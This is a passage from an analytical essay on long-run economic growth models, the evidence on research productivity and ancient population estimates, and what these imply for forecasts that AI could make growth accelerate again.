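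Jones's model matches the historical population figures exactly, but the fit proves little because he chooses, for each period, either the share of output that went to inventors or a temporary loss of productivity. When he runs the model forward, population growth peaks in 2025, more than half a century after the real peak. World population then reaches more than 25 billion around 2100, about two and a half times the United Nations projection. If he assumes that earlier discoveries make new ones no easier, it passes 250 billion before it levels off.

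Jones's best-known result depends on the same adjustments. The number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BCE and the twentieth century. Jones attributes a factor of 108 to a larger population, a factor of 4 to new ideas building on old ones, and a factor of 245 to institutions such as property rights, which allowed inventors to earn more from their work. He calculates that without the twentieth-century improvement in institutions, the Industrial Revolution would have come more than 300 years later.

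The factor of 245 measures what the rest of the model can't explain. Jones's calculation puts the inventors' share at zero from 500 BCE to 600 CE, when Euclid lived, and again in the seventeenth century, when Newton did. Population grew slowly or not at all in those periods, and the model can account for that only if nobody invented anything. If Jones is even partly right about institutions, though, they offer another reason for the acceleration to end. In his figures, the share of output that goes to inventors rises from 0.4% in the nineteenth century to 5% in the twentieth, and it cannot rise another 245-fold because it cannot exceed 100%.

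The assumption that births fall as countries develop is better supported than the models. The American demographer Warren Thompson described the pattern in 1929, using countries where it had already happened. Birth rates in most of Asia and Latin America fell decades later. Thompson's prediction came when world population growth was still speeding up, although it concerned births and not economic growth.

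There is also independent evidence for each part of the mechanism, and it varies a good deal in quality.

The link from technology to population is the best established. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, wages rose and the number of people began to recover, as Malthus would have expected. Galor and Weil cite estimates that real wages in England were about the same in 1800 as in 1300, despite five centuries of improving technology. The potato allowed Ireland's population to grow enormously without making the Irish any richer. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before industrialisation and found that those with better land and more advanced technology had denser populations but not noticeably higher incomes. They measured technology by how early people in a region had taken up farming, which depended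 partly on the local plants and animals. Their results therefore support the Malthusian half of Kremer's model and are consistent with Diamond's explanation of the other half.

When the green revolution brought new crop varieties to India, schooling became more valuable and more children enrolled. This evidence from outside Europe supports the first step in Galor and Weil's argument linking schooling to smaller families, but it doesn't show that parents had fewer children as a result.

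The link from population to ideas has the least direct support. Besides the evidence from the five regions, Kremer argues against the alternative that technology grows faster as its level rises, regardless of population. To reproduce the past acceleration this way, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with the cube of its level. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have become eight times as high, and it did not. This rules out that explanation, but it doesn't rule out a series of separate causes, such as farming, then ocean trade, then coal.

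### Did new ideas drive growth before industry?

Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* tests the hypothesis that he traces to Kremer's paper, and he doubts both the mechanism and the data. In the comments on that post, he suggests that farming societies probably grew mainly by clearing land, spreading and breeding crops and animals, accumulating capital such as draft animals, and gradually improving their methods through practice. Organised research played almost no part. For the time before farming, he thinks human evolution may have been the main cause of growth.

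Some sources of growth before 1800 were ideas in Kremer's sense. A hardier variety of wheat or a better way to drain a field is nonrival, meaning that any number of farmers can use it at once. Kremer's inventors need only be lucky or clever, not scientists, so the lack of research before 1800 is a weak objection. Cleared land and oxen, however, are rival. A society with twice as many people, fields and oxen produces only twice as much. Growth from these sources can be steady, but it does not speed up as the society gets larger.

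This limits what Garfinkel's list can explain. If the growth rate rose over thousands of years, clearing land cannot be the whole reason, and either ideas or a succession of special causes must account for the rest. If the growth rate did not rise much before 1500, land and livestock may be enough. One of Kremer's tests gives this second possibility limited support. It suggests that population grew faster before 200 BCE than his line implies, which he tentatively attributes to the settlement of new land and to biological evolution.

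Evidence from foragers doesn't clearly show whether more people meant faster growth. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes modern humans making very little technical progress over tens of millennia before farming. Kremer's model also predicts this, because a few million people produce few inventions. But a changeable climate, or a way of life that made it hard to store food and tools, could also have slowed progress at any population size.

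Growth clearly picked up in the centuries after 1500, when ships carried maize and potatoes from the Americas to the Old World. That transfer cannot happen again, and Garfinkel regards it as close to a fluke that makes the underlying pattern harder to see. Galor and Weil suggest that land in the Americas also helped Europe by supplying food and taking in migrants just when incomes were starting to rise and births had not yet begun to fall. Kremer could answer that a larger, more inventive population was more likely to build ships that could cross an ocean. This is possible, but a theory that can explain every event of this kind is hard to test.

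If Garfinkel is right about the causes of growth before industry, forecasters who expect AI to restart the ideas feedback loop lose their historical example of it. Critics could also no longer explain the end of the acceleration by falling birth rates, because births would not have been driving it. They could still point to more than a century of steady growth at the frontier, but they would have no theory of why it has been steady.

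## Does slower productivity growth make the objection stronger?

Productivity growth at the frontier slowed after about 1973, some ninety years after birth rates began to fall in richer countries. It recovered for about a decade from the mid-1990s and then slowed again, while the number of researchers kept rising. Critics of AI growth forecasts can therefore also argue that research now yields less for the same effort. This could weaken the forecasts more than falling births do, because AI systems might replace missing researchers but would face the same difficult problems.

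### The slowdown, and the pick-up since 2019

Economists measure productivity in two ways. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with hours, machines and workers' skills combined, so it rises only when an economy gets more out of the same inputs. Economists usually use TFP as a stand-in for the level of technology, A, although it also reflects regulation, management and errors in the data.

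| Period | US output per hour, growth per year | US total factor productivity, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% | about 2% |
| 1973–1995 | about 1.5% | about 0.5% |
| 1995–2004 | about 3% | about 1.8% |
| 2004–2019 | about 1.4% | about 0.5% |
| 2019–2026 | 2.2% | no clear pick-up |

The output-per-hour figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and cover businesses outside farming. The TFP figures are rounded from John Fernald's series at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which also removes the effect of booms and slumps. The number of US researchers rose over the last two periods, from about 1.0 million in 2000 to about 1.6 million in 2021, according to the OECD.

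Official statistics are poor at measuring the value of free online services, which might account for some of the slowdown but probably not most of it. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, calculated in 2017 that the slowdown after 2004 had left annual US output nearly $3 trillion lower by 2015 than it would otherwise have been, far more than plausible estimates of what the free services were worth.

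Output per hour has grown faster since the pandemic. It fell by 1.5% in 2022, then rose by 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, according to the March edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, but it was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, as The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports. Single quarters are weak evidence, partly because the figures are revised. The third-quarter release revised second-quarter growth up from 1.4% to 2.1%.

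Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, clearly faster than the 1.5% of 2007–2019, but BLS puts the average since 1947 at 2.1%. Growth has returned to its postwar average, and it would have to rise well above that to count as the start of an acceleration.

AI probably explains little of the improvement so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small and that the pick-up mostly began before generative AI spread. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told the journalist 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Output per hour rose by roughly 14% over that time. Furman expects growth of around 2.5% a year from now on and rejects the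 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

TFP shows even less sign of a change. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, attribute the recent gains to better tools for workers and find no strong evidence yet of a high-growth period. They note that the signals were similarly mixed in the early 1990s, before productivity took off. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 in July 2026 that by his calculations TFP was falling that year. He spoke before the upward revision and the strong third quarter.

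### The idea equation

Charles Jones proposed a simple equation in 1995 for how research improves technology. One common way to write it is:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Ȧ is the amount by which technology improves in a year. L is research effort, which for now means the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but increases it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

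The last term, A^(1−β), covers the effect of earlier discoveries on new ones. Earlier discoveries can help, as calculus helped physicists, but they also use up the easy finds. The exponent β sets the balance between these effects:

- If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year, as in Kremer's simple model.
- If β is 1, they add the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage shrinks.
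- If β is above 1, even the absolute amount shrinks.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of technology = δ × L^λ / A^β

This stays constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow at the same pace. If research effort grows at n a year and technology at g, the top grows at λ × n and the bottom at β × g. Setting the two equal gives:

g = λ × n / β

So whenever β is above 0, steady growth needs a steadily growing number of researchers, not just a large one. Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and technology is growing by 1% a year when the number of researchers stops rising. Growth then halves in about 33 years and falls to 0.25% a year after a century. Permanently doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate at first, but the extra growth would fade, and technology would end up about 26% higher than otherwise.

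Technology growth tends toward λ × n / β. If it is faster than that, research gets harder faster than effort increases, and growth slows. If it is slower, the reverse happens. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Researchers produce the growth, but its long-run rate depends on how fast their number can increase, which depends on population growth.

### Measuring how hard ideas are to find

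The equation allows any value of β, so β has to be estimated from data. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. It measures effort as research spending divided by the average wage of highly skilled workers, which converts spending on laboratories and computers into an equivalent number of researchers.

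Totals for the whole economy can be misleading. An economy that makes ten times as many kinds of product might employ ten times as many researchers without any of them becoming less effective at improving a particular product. Bloom and his co-authors therefore also studied individual technologies, for which they could measure both progress and research effort.

| Area | Measure of progress | Research effort | Research productivity |
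|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | TFP growth | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip, up about 35% a year | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Yield per acre | Up more than 20-fold for corn, on a narrow count | Down about 5% a year |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | New types of drug approved in the US | Up 9-fold | Down 5-fold |
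| Cancer, 1985–2006 | Years of life saved per 100,000 people | Number of clinical trials | From more than 8 years per trial to about 1 |

For the whole economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the United States had to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant. Effort grew a little more slowly than that, and TFP growth fell by a little under half. If λ is 1, the implied β is 3.1 for the whole economy but only 0.2 for chips, because chip density improved so quickly that even an 18-fold rise in effort was small by comparison.

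Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. If a team adds the same amount to technology every year, its percentage contribution falls, although its work has arguably not become any harder. By this standard, ideas are getting harder to find only if β is above 1. Chips no longer meet the test, since each researcher was adding far more transistors per chip in 2014 than in 1971. The economy as a whole still does. Technology roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s while its growth rate almost halved, so the yearly addition rose less than twofold. Research effort rose 23-fold, so each researcher added less than a tenth as much as before.

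TFP is also a poor measure of ideas. Italy's TFP has fallen since about 2000, presumably without any loss of technical knowledge. But most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the rise in research effort. Even if technology had kept growing at its 1930s pace and the statistics had missed it, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold.

The measure of research effort is more vulnerable to error. Few people in the 1930s had "research" in their job title, and mechanics and farmers made improvements that no survey of research spending recorded. Firms now have tax reasons to label more of their work as research. Both would exaggerate the growth in effort. Researchers also duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a 23-fold increase in researchers raises useful effort less than fivefold, and research productivity falls about eightfold.

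Studies of single products have a different bias. A product may become harder to improve as it ages, while researchers move on to newer ones that are easier to improve. This could explain the results for corn or cancer, but it doesn't explain why the whole economy, which includes the newer products, shows the same pattern. The estimates could be well off, but β for the whole economy seems unlikely to be close to 0.

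### One break or two?

Critics can read this as a second break, separate from the fall in births. Population stopped responding to output, and research also became less productive. An AI system that did a scientist's work would then face the same difficulty as the scientist. Restoring the link between output and research effort would not be enough to restore accelerating growth, because the same effort now produces less progress than it once did.

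Jones would instead explain this with semi-endogenous theory, in which ideas were always getting harder to find and growth slows when research effort grows more slowly. In a 2022 review he divides US growth in output per person since the 1950s, about 2% a year, into its sources. Only about 0.3 percentage points come from population growth. Most of the rest comes from longer schooling, a rising share of workers doing research, and better use of talent as barriers to women and Black Americans fell. None of these can continue forever, since people can't spend their whole lives in school and not everyone can be a researcher. The theory therefore predicts weaker growth, and the slowdown gives no reason beyond the fall in births to doubt that a large increase in AI research effort could speed growth up.

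The timing fits neither account well. With β at 3.1 and TFP growing by 2% a year in 1973, TFP growth would not have fallen to 1% until about 1989, or to 0.5% until about 2021, even if research effort had stopped growing in 1973. In fact effort kept growing, yet TFP growth fell to about 0.5% within a few years. Ideas becoming gradually harder to find cannot explain such a sudden fall, or the recovery of 1995–2004. Oil prices and the exhaustion of a few very productive technologies, such as electric power and motor transport, are better candidates for the slowdown, and the spread of computers is a better candidate for the recovery. The long decline since the 1930s is reasonable evidence for Jones's theory, but the 1973 slowdown adds little to it.

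A different calculation is more troubling for the ideas feedback loop. In Kremer's model of a farming economy, where land accounts for a third of output, 1% better technology eventually supports 3% more people, and so 3% more potential inventors. If λ is 1, growth accelerates only if β is less than 3. The estimate of β for the modern US economy is 3.1. If ideas had been as hard to find in 5000 BCE as they were in the twentieth century, a larger population would barely have kept growth steady, and the loop would not explain the ancient acceleration.

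This problem could be resolved in two ways. The land share may be lower than one-third, a figure Kremer called generous. With a share of one-quarter, 1% better technology supports 4% more people, which is easily enough for growth to accelerate. Or ideas may have been easier to find in the past, which would mean that research did go through a break of its own. The estimate of 3.1 is too rough to show which explanation is right, particularly when applied to farmers who did no formal research. But forecasters who cite both the ancient acceleration and the modern evidence on research need to show that one set of numbers fits both.

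### Acceleration with falling returns

Roodman points out that declining research productivity does not by itself rule out accelerating growth. In his model, with plausible values, increasing returns to all the inputs together are enough to make total growth speed up even while each unit of investment in technology yields less and less. The same thing happened in the previous section's farming example, where β was 2.

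Roodman's reply is correct, but it requires every input, including labour, to respond to output, and population no longer does. In the modern version of the example, machines alone could keep growth accelerating only if β were below about 0.5, and Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about 3. The reply refutes the claim that growth cannot accelerate when ideas get harder to find. It does not show that anything now makes research effort respond strongly enough to output for growth to accelerate, and it leaves open whether AI labour could.

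### What happens if the number of people falls?

Semi-endogenous growth needs more and more researchers, but in most rich countries women now have too few children to keep the population constant. In the model Jones presents in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), research effort falls along with population. The yearly gains in technology then shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total, so technology keeps improving but approaches a ceiling.

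Solving the idea equation for this case gives the height of the ceiling:

final technology / today's technology = (1 + β × g / (λ × d))^(1/β)

Here g is today's growth rate of technology and d is the rate at which population falls. If g is 1% a year, d is 0.5% a year, λ is 1 and β is 3.1, technology levels off at 1.9 times today's level as the population shrinks towards zero. If β is instead close to 0, the most favourable case for research, technology still stops growing, but at about seven times today's level.

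Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. The alternative is the Expanding Cosmos, in which population, knowledge and incomes all keep growing. In his model, parents have fewer children than a society would choose if it took into account that each additional person may have ideas that benefit everyone else. But if the society waits too long to act on this, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet, because by then the gain from each further idea is too small to justify the cost of raising more people.

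The model makes research effort a fixed share of the population, which is too pessimistic for the next few decades. Researchers are only about 1% of workers even in the United States, and China and India have far more potential researchers than actual ones. A rising share could offset a falling population for a long time. Davidson still considers stagnation a highly plausible outcome for this century, alongside explosive growth. Semi-endogenous theory predicts growth below 2% without AI or a very large rise in the share of researchers, so forecasters who use it can hardly treat 2% as the safe default.

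### Why is steady growth so hard to explain?

Most of the models that Davidson found economists using to project world output to 2100 assume that technology improves at a constant rate, without explaining why, and take the number of workers from population projections. They project steady growth because it is built into their assumptions.

Roodman removes what he calls the asymmetries from the standard growth model, so that output determines every input and nothing grows at a rate set outside the model. Steady positive growth then almost never occurs, because it requires the feedback from output to inputs to have exactly the right strength. Otherwise, the system either speeds up or fades away.

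If the number of researchers is constant, the idea equation gives steady growth only when β is exactly 0. Suppose technology starts out growing by 2% a year. If β is 0.1, growth falls to about 1.5% after 150 years. If β is −0.1, meaning that earlier discoveries help later research slightly more than they hinder it, growth rises to about 2.9% after 150 years and becomes infinite after 500. The theory gives no reason for β to be exactly 0, and the evidence on research productivity puts it far from 0.

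Jones attributes steady economic growth to population growth. People have children in proportion to their number, so constant birth and death rates make a population grow exponentially without any fine-tuning. Roodman thinks this is the most sensible explanation available, but he notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person grew at about the same rate throughout.

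The idea equation can accommodate this, because inventors outside the United States also contributed and the share of people doing research rose as population growth fell. On this account, the steady 2% was something of a coincidence, because temporary increases in schooling, research and the use of talent added up to about the same rate for more than a century. That is possible, but the sum need not stay the same once some of those increases run out.

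Roodman concludes that the steady growth of the last two centuries might be a temporary departure from accelerating growth or the beginning of a long slowdown. The slowdown is better supported. Steady growth is hard to derive, but this shows that economists lack a good theory of it, and the economy may be stable for reasons they have not found. Falling births, however, are known to slow growth in the number of researchers, which is predicted to slow economic growth. Growth can accelerate again only if something replaces the missing researchers, and there is no sign in the productivity figures up to late 2026 that this has begun.

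## Can the ancient figures show that growth accelerated?

Forecasters cite the long acceleration as a precedent for what AI might do, and critics say it has ended, but both assume it happened. Almost all the evidence for acceleration before 1500 comes from a few people's estimates of world population in periods when hardly anyone was counting.

### Where the numbers come from

For dates before 10,000 BCE, most series use three figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. He put the human population at 125,000 in one million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. The figure for 300,000 BCE amounts to 0.012 people per square kilometre on 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) called such figures "forty year old speculations" and preferred others, including a 1984 estimate of half a million people for the period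 between one million and 500,000 years ago. Roodman found that the area and density given for that estimate multiply to 9.65 million. He wrote to the estimate's author, who was quick to assume that the paper contained a mistake.

The main source of population figures from 10,000 BCE onwards is the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote historical atlases for general readers. Kremer took his figures from the atlas for every date between 10,000 BCE and 1900. Angus Maddison used it to fill gaps in his figures after 1500 and relied on it heavily for earlier dates.

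According to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note to William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, only Maddison's project and Brad De Long, an economist at Berkeley, have tried to estimate world output over the long run with something close to the best methods. De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) multiplies Kremer's population figures by his own estimates of income per person, so all the long series share a source.

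| Series | Population before 1500 | Income per person before 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Deevey, then McEvedy and Jones | Not estimated |
| De Long | Kremer's figures | Inferred from population growth |
| Maddison (from 1 CE) | Mostly McEvedy and Jones | Estimates for 1, 1000 and 1500 |
| Roodman | Deevey, then McEvedy and Jones | $400 up to 10,000 BCE, Maddison from 1 CE, interpolation for dates between his estimates |

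The newest series, Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, was updated in July 2026. It starts in 1 CE and still draws on Maddison's 2010 database.

Roodman notes that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of their accuracy because authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. McEvedy and Jones wrote that their totals agreed with earlier ones largely because they had made them agree. De Long wrote that the closeness of the estimates did not make them correct, "just that they are the same". The one outlier he found, by Blaxter, puts the population around 5000 BCE at about eight times the other estimates.

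### How De Long inferred income

Maddison had estimated world income per person only from 1820, so De Long needed another way to estimate earlier incomes. He noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of world population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person. He took this as a Malthusian law and used it to infer earlier incomes from Kremer's population figures. His estimates are therefore higher where those figures show faster growth.

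In his table, income per person is about $340 a year when the population isn't growing, and about $12 higher for every 0.01 percentage points of population growth. That gives $344 in 10,000 BCE, $494 in 1000 CE and $331 in 1300, when population had stopped growing.

This matters because other people use the series to test whether growth depends on the size of the economy. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, for instance, plots De Long's figures and reports that growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the world economy. De Long assumed a different relationship, that population growth rises with income per person. But output is population times income per person, so faster population growth in his series also makes the economy larger. The link between fast growth and a large economy is therefore partly a result of how he constructed the series.

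De Long's estimate of world output rises about 158-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500. Population growth accounts for a factor of 106 and income per person for a factor of only 1.5. He also published a version that holds income per person constant before 1500, so that output grows in proportion to population. Either way, his early output figures add almost no information to Kremer's population figures, so fitting one hyperbola to ancient population and another to ancient output uses the same evidence twice.

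In a separate adjustment, De Long multiplied growth in income since 1800 by four to reflect goods such as antibiotics and aircraft that nobody could have bought in 1800. He called the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary and also published figures without it. It raises average output growth between 1800 and 2000 from about 2.1% to 2.8% a year without changing any earlier growth rate, so his preferred series shows a sharper acceleration than the underlying figures. Roodman leaves the adjustment out because goods also improved between 800 and 1800, and nobody knows by how much.

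When De Long republished the work as Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), he added that economists who lack data can "make data up out of thin air" by reasoning from slow population growth. People with plenty of land and food can double their numbers in a generation, as European settlers did in the Americas, which is growth of about 2.5% a year. World population grew by only about 0.07% a year from 5000 BCE to 1345, so most people must have been very poor.

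That argument is better than it sounds, because the gap between 0.07% and 2.5% is too wide for even a large error in the population figures to close. Skeletons also support it. Men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 inches today, and heights show no consistent trend between the beginning of farming and industrialisation. So income before 1500 was low and fairly flat, and the doubt is about the population figures.

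### How Roodman joined the sources

Roodman rejected De Long's method because it takes a relationship from a period when incomes were rising above subsistence and applies it to an earlier period when they were not. De Long's estimates also conflict with Maddison's later ones. Maddison's show income falling slightly from $467 in year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rising to $566 in 1500. De Long's show it rising from $404 to $494 over the first thousand years, then barely changing.

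Roodman instead assumed that income moved with population between the dates for which he had income estimates. As a result, average income in his series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans better off.

He made some allowance for bad data. He took error margins from a database built for climate modelling. They are ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE, ±25% for 1700 and ±1% for 2000. In his fit, the oldest observations count for about a third as much as modern ones. He then shifted the whole series by these margins and fitted the model again.

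| Change to Roodman's data | Scale exponent B | Median date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Lower the early figures (10,000 BCE by 63%, 1 CE by 53%) | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Raise the early figures (10,000 BCE 2.7-fold, 1 CE 2.1-fold) | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Add Deevey's three figures | 0.63 | 2041 |

He also tried De Long's series. With both series ending in 2000, the switch lowers B from 0.60 to 0.52 and moves the median date from 2031 to 2022.

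So the forecast date is not sensitive to errors of this kind. But Roodman moved all the early figures in the same direction, so he didn't test what happens if one figure is wrong relative to its neighbours. That kind of error matters more when the question is whether growth accelerated before industry. The much better-measured acceleration since 1700 also supports his fit.

### Guinnane on the atlas

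The Yale economic historian Timothy Guinnane examined the atlas in detail in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021). His criticism is aimed mainly at economists who use the atlas to compare countries, and he credits McEvedy and Jones with candour. They told readers that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They wrote that there were almost no data for Germany until the late Middle Ages and nothing to go on for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but they gave figures for both anyway. For Burma they cited a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, but their estimates begin in 400 BCE.

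Guinnane inferred from the numbers how they had filled the gaps. Often they seem to have chosen a round growth rate and calculated the population from it. Between the years 1 and 1000, the populations of 35% of the countries in the atlas exactly double, and 63% change by a multiple of 50%. Sometimes they based a country's figures on a neighbour's. Afghanistan has half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800.

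McEvedy and Jones also estimated population from the state of the economy. Their figures for Poland before the fourteenth century depend on "likely" population densities, meaning their view of how many people that sort of economy could feed. A researcher who uses these figures to measure how the economy was doing is therefore measuring McEvedy and Jones's opinion of it. Maddison chose their African figures over older ones because McEvedy and Jones assumed a more dynamic growth process, but neither he nor they offered independent evidence about African economies.

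The most damaging passage for the question of acceleration is about world population in year 1. McEvedy and Jones defended their figure, about 100 million below the one for 1000, because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone accepted. Guinnane reads this as a belief that population grew at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. If so, they shaped one of the most important points in the series to match an assumption about growth, and a later test of whether growth was exponential is partly a test of that assumption.

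The atlas can be far off even for a well-documented country such as England. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield started from the 1841 census and worked back to 1541 using estimates of births, deaths and migration.

| England and Wales, population growth per year | McEvedy and Jones | Wrigley and Schofield |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% | 0.50% |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26% | −0.07% |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10% | 0.26% |

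The atlas has growth slowing throughout. In the better figures it stops and then resumes.

Guinnane also objects to how McEvedy and Jones rounded their figures and split regions into countries. They rounded populations below 1 million to the nearest 100,000, those between 1 and 10 million to the nearest 250,000, and so on up to the nearest 25 million. They have Portugal growing 39%, from 900,000 people in 1400 to 1.25 million in 1500, but their unrounded estimates could imply growth of anywhere from about 20% to about 60%. Economists often assume that data errors are random and unrelated to the true value, because such errors in the outcome being studied do not bias the result. Rounding more coarsely for bigger countries breaks that assumption. Guinnane simulated the unrounded figures and found that the rounding error was correlated with population in at least 72% of his simulations, and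 in more than 90% in some versions.

The atlas divides Africa into only 12 regions. Later economists split these into about 50 countries, either by applying each country's share of its region's population in 1950 or by assuming that population density was the same throughout a region. For 1500, the second method gives Malawi about a fifth as many people as the first, and Côte d'Ivoire nearly three times as many. Under both methods, every country in a region grows at the same rate, so the 50 countries carry no more information about growth than the 12 regions. Guinnane tested both methods on the American states, whose past populations are known, and found median errors for 1900 of 20% for the first and 44% for the second.

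Guinnane then reran a well-known study by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, which found that the potato increased population in the Old World. Without the split African countries, the estimated effect fell only from 0.033 to 0.030, but it was no longer statistically significant because fewer observations made it less certain. He also removed the split countries from Ashraf and Galor's analysis, which found that better land led to denser populations and is part of the evidence for the Malthusian half of Kremer's model. That effect remained significant, but its size changed dramatically.

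Rounding and country splits barely affect the world total. An error of up to 2.5 million is small against a population of 170 million, and splitting Africa into 50 countries doesn't change its total population. The guesses, the copied growth rates and the smooth curve do affect the world total, and adding up many countries doesn't average out any errors they introduce when the same two people made the same assumption about all of them.

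### A regression that stops in 1700

Ben Garfinkel took a similar view of the data in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He still asked what the figures would show if they were right.

He fitted the growth equation, with population as the level, to the data up to 1700. Only data from before industry can show whether growth was already accelerating. Suppose population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown steadily at 2% a year. A fit to the whole period would still show growth rising with population, because growth was zero when the population was small and 2% when it was large.

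Garfinkel's estimate of B for this period lies between about −0.2 and 0.5. The range includes 0, so he could not reject exponential growth. Kremer's value of 1 is well outside the range, but Roodman's estimate is close to the top of it. The data therefore neither establish nor rule out hyperbolic growth.

He also tried giving more weight to estimates that cover longer periods. B was then clearly above 0 for most of the record, but mainly because of one data point, the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. When he removed it, the evidence for acceleration before roughly the Industrial Revolution disappeared again.

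Errors in the data probably push Garfinkel's estimates down. If the population figure for some date is too low, growth after that date looks faster than it was, so small populations appear to grow quickly, whereas hyperbolic growth predicts that they grow slowly. Garfinkel puts little weight on the regression in either direction, because he thinks many of the figures are close to armchair guesses.

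### Counting charcoal

Archaeologists also estimate ancient populations from radiocarbon dates, which show when a plant or animal was alive. More people leave behind more charcoal, bone and seeds, so adding up the dates for a region gives a curve that should rise and fall with its population. EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* describes a project led by Stephen Shennan of University College London that collected more than 13,500 dates from 12 regions of Europe.

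The curves that Garfinkel looked at mostly show a sudden surge, often around the time that intensive farming began in a region, followed by a long period of little growth or decline. Over the few thousand years around a surge, population grew about as fast as the world did between 1 and 1500 CE, by the standard estimates. If that is right, the world grew no faster in those centuries than some regions had earlier. The surges could also be brief and strong. *Addressing the intensity of changes in the prehistoric population dynamics*, which covers sites in Serbia from about 6250 to 5300 BCE, reports an early episode of growth faster than the estimated average for the continent.

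These curves do not depend on McEvedy and Jones, and cemeteries provide some support for them. European burials include a larger share of young people after farming arrived, a sign of higher birth rates. But old remains decay, archaeologists dig more in some places than others, and researchers who use the method admit that it has many sources of error. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano raised the more specific problem that people who settle down and take up farming leave different things behind, so the number of datable remains per person may change during the transition the curve is supposed to measure. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for this question.

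Even accurate regional curves would be weak evidence about growth in the world as a whole, because farming began at different times in different places. A series of local surges, each larger than the last, could add up to either a smooth acceleration or steady growth.

### Christiano's 13,000-fold

Christiano thought a regression on growth rates was the wrong test because it is so sensitive to noise. He proposed comparing dates as far apart as possible.

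Suppose growth between year 0 and 1700 was fivefold. If the same rate had applied for the previous 10,000 years, the total growth over that time would have been:

5^(10,000 / 1,700) ≈ 13,000-fold

The standard figures show far less growth than this. De Long's estimate of world output rises about 50-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. If the human population had grown 13,000-fold to reach 170 million by year 1, it would have been about 13,000 in 10,000 BCE, the size of a small town. Growth must therefore have been slower before year 1 than after it.

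A fivefold increase is about right for output but too high for population, which grows only 3.6-fold by 1700 in Kremer's figures. Using 3.6 implies that earlier growth was about 1,800-fold, which is still impossible.

But Christiano pointed out that the calculation magnifies any error in the figure for year 1. If that figure is too low and the actual growth from then to 1500 was only twofold, the same rate would imply about 100-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, which is far more plausible. He accepted that the figure could well be wrong by a factor of two, which would make it useless for inferring growth rates.

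A much smaller error would be enough to make constant growth look like acceleration. With 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500, the average growth rate would be the same before and after year 1 if the population that year was about 230 million. That is 36% above the atlas's 170 million and roughly the figure Maddison used, because he preferred higher estimates for Asia.

The starting date matters as much. The table shows Christiano's calculation repeated for growth up to 1500, which avoids the surge after Columbus, using two different figures for year 1.

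| Population in year 1 | Starting from | Growth up to year 1 in the estimates | Growth if the rate of 1–1500 had applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 10,000 BCE | 42-fold | 450-fold |
| 170 million | 5000 BCE | 34-fold | 21-fold |
| 230 million | 10,000 BCE | 58-fold | 60-fold |
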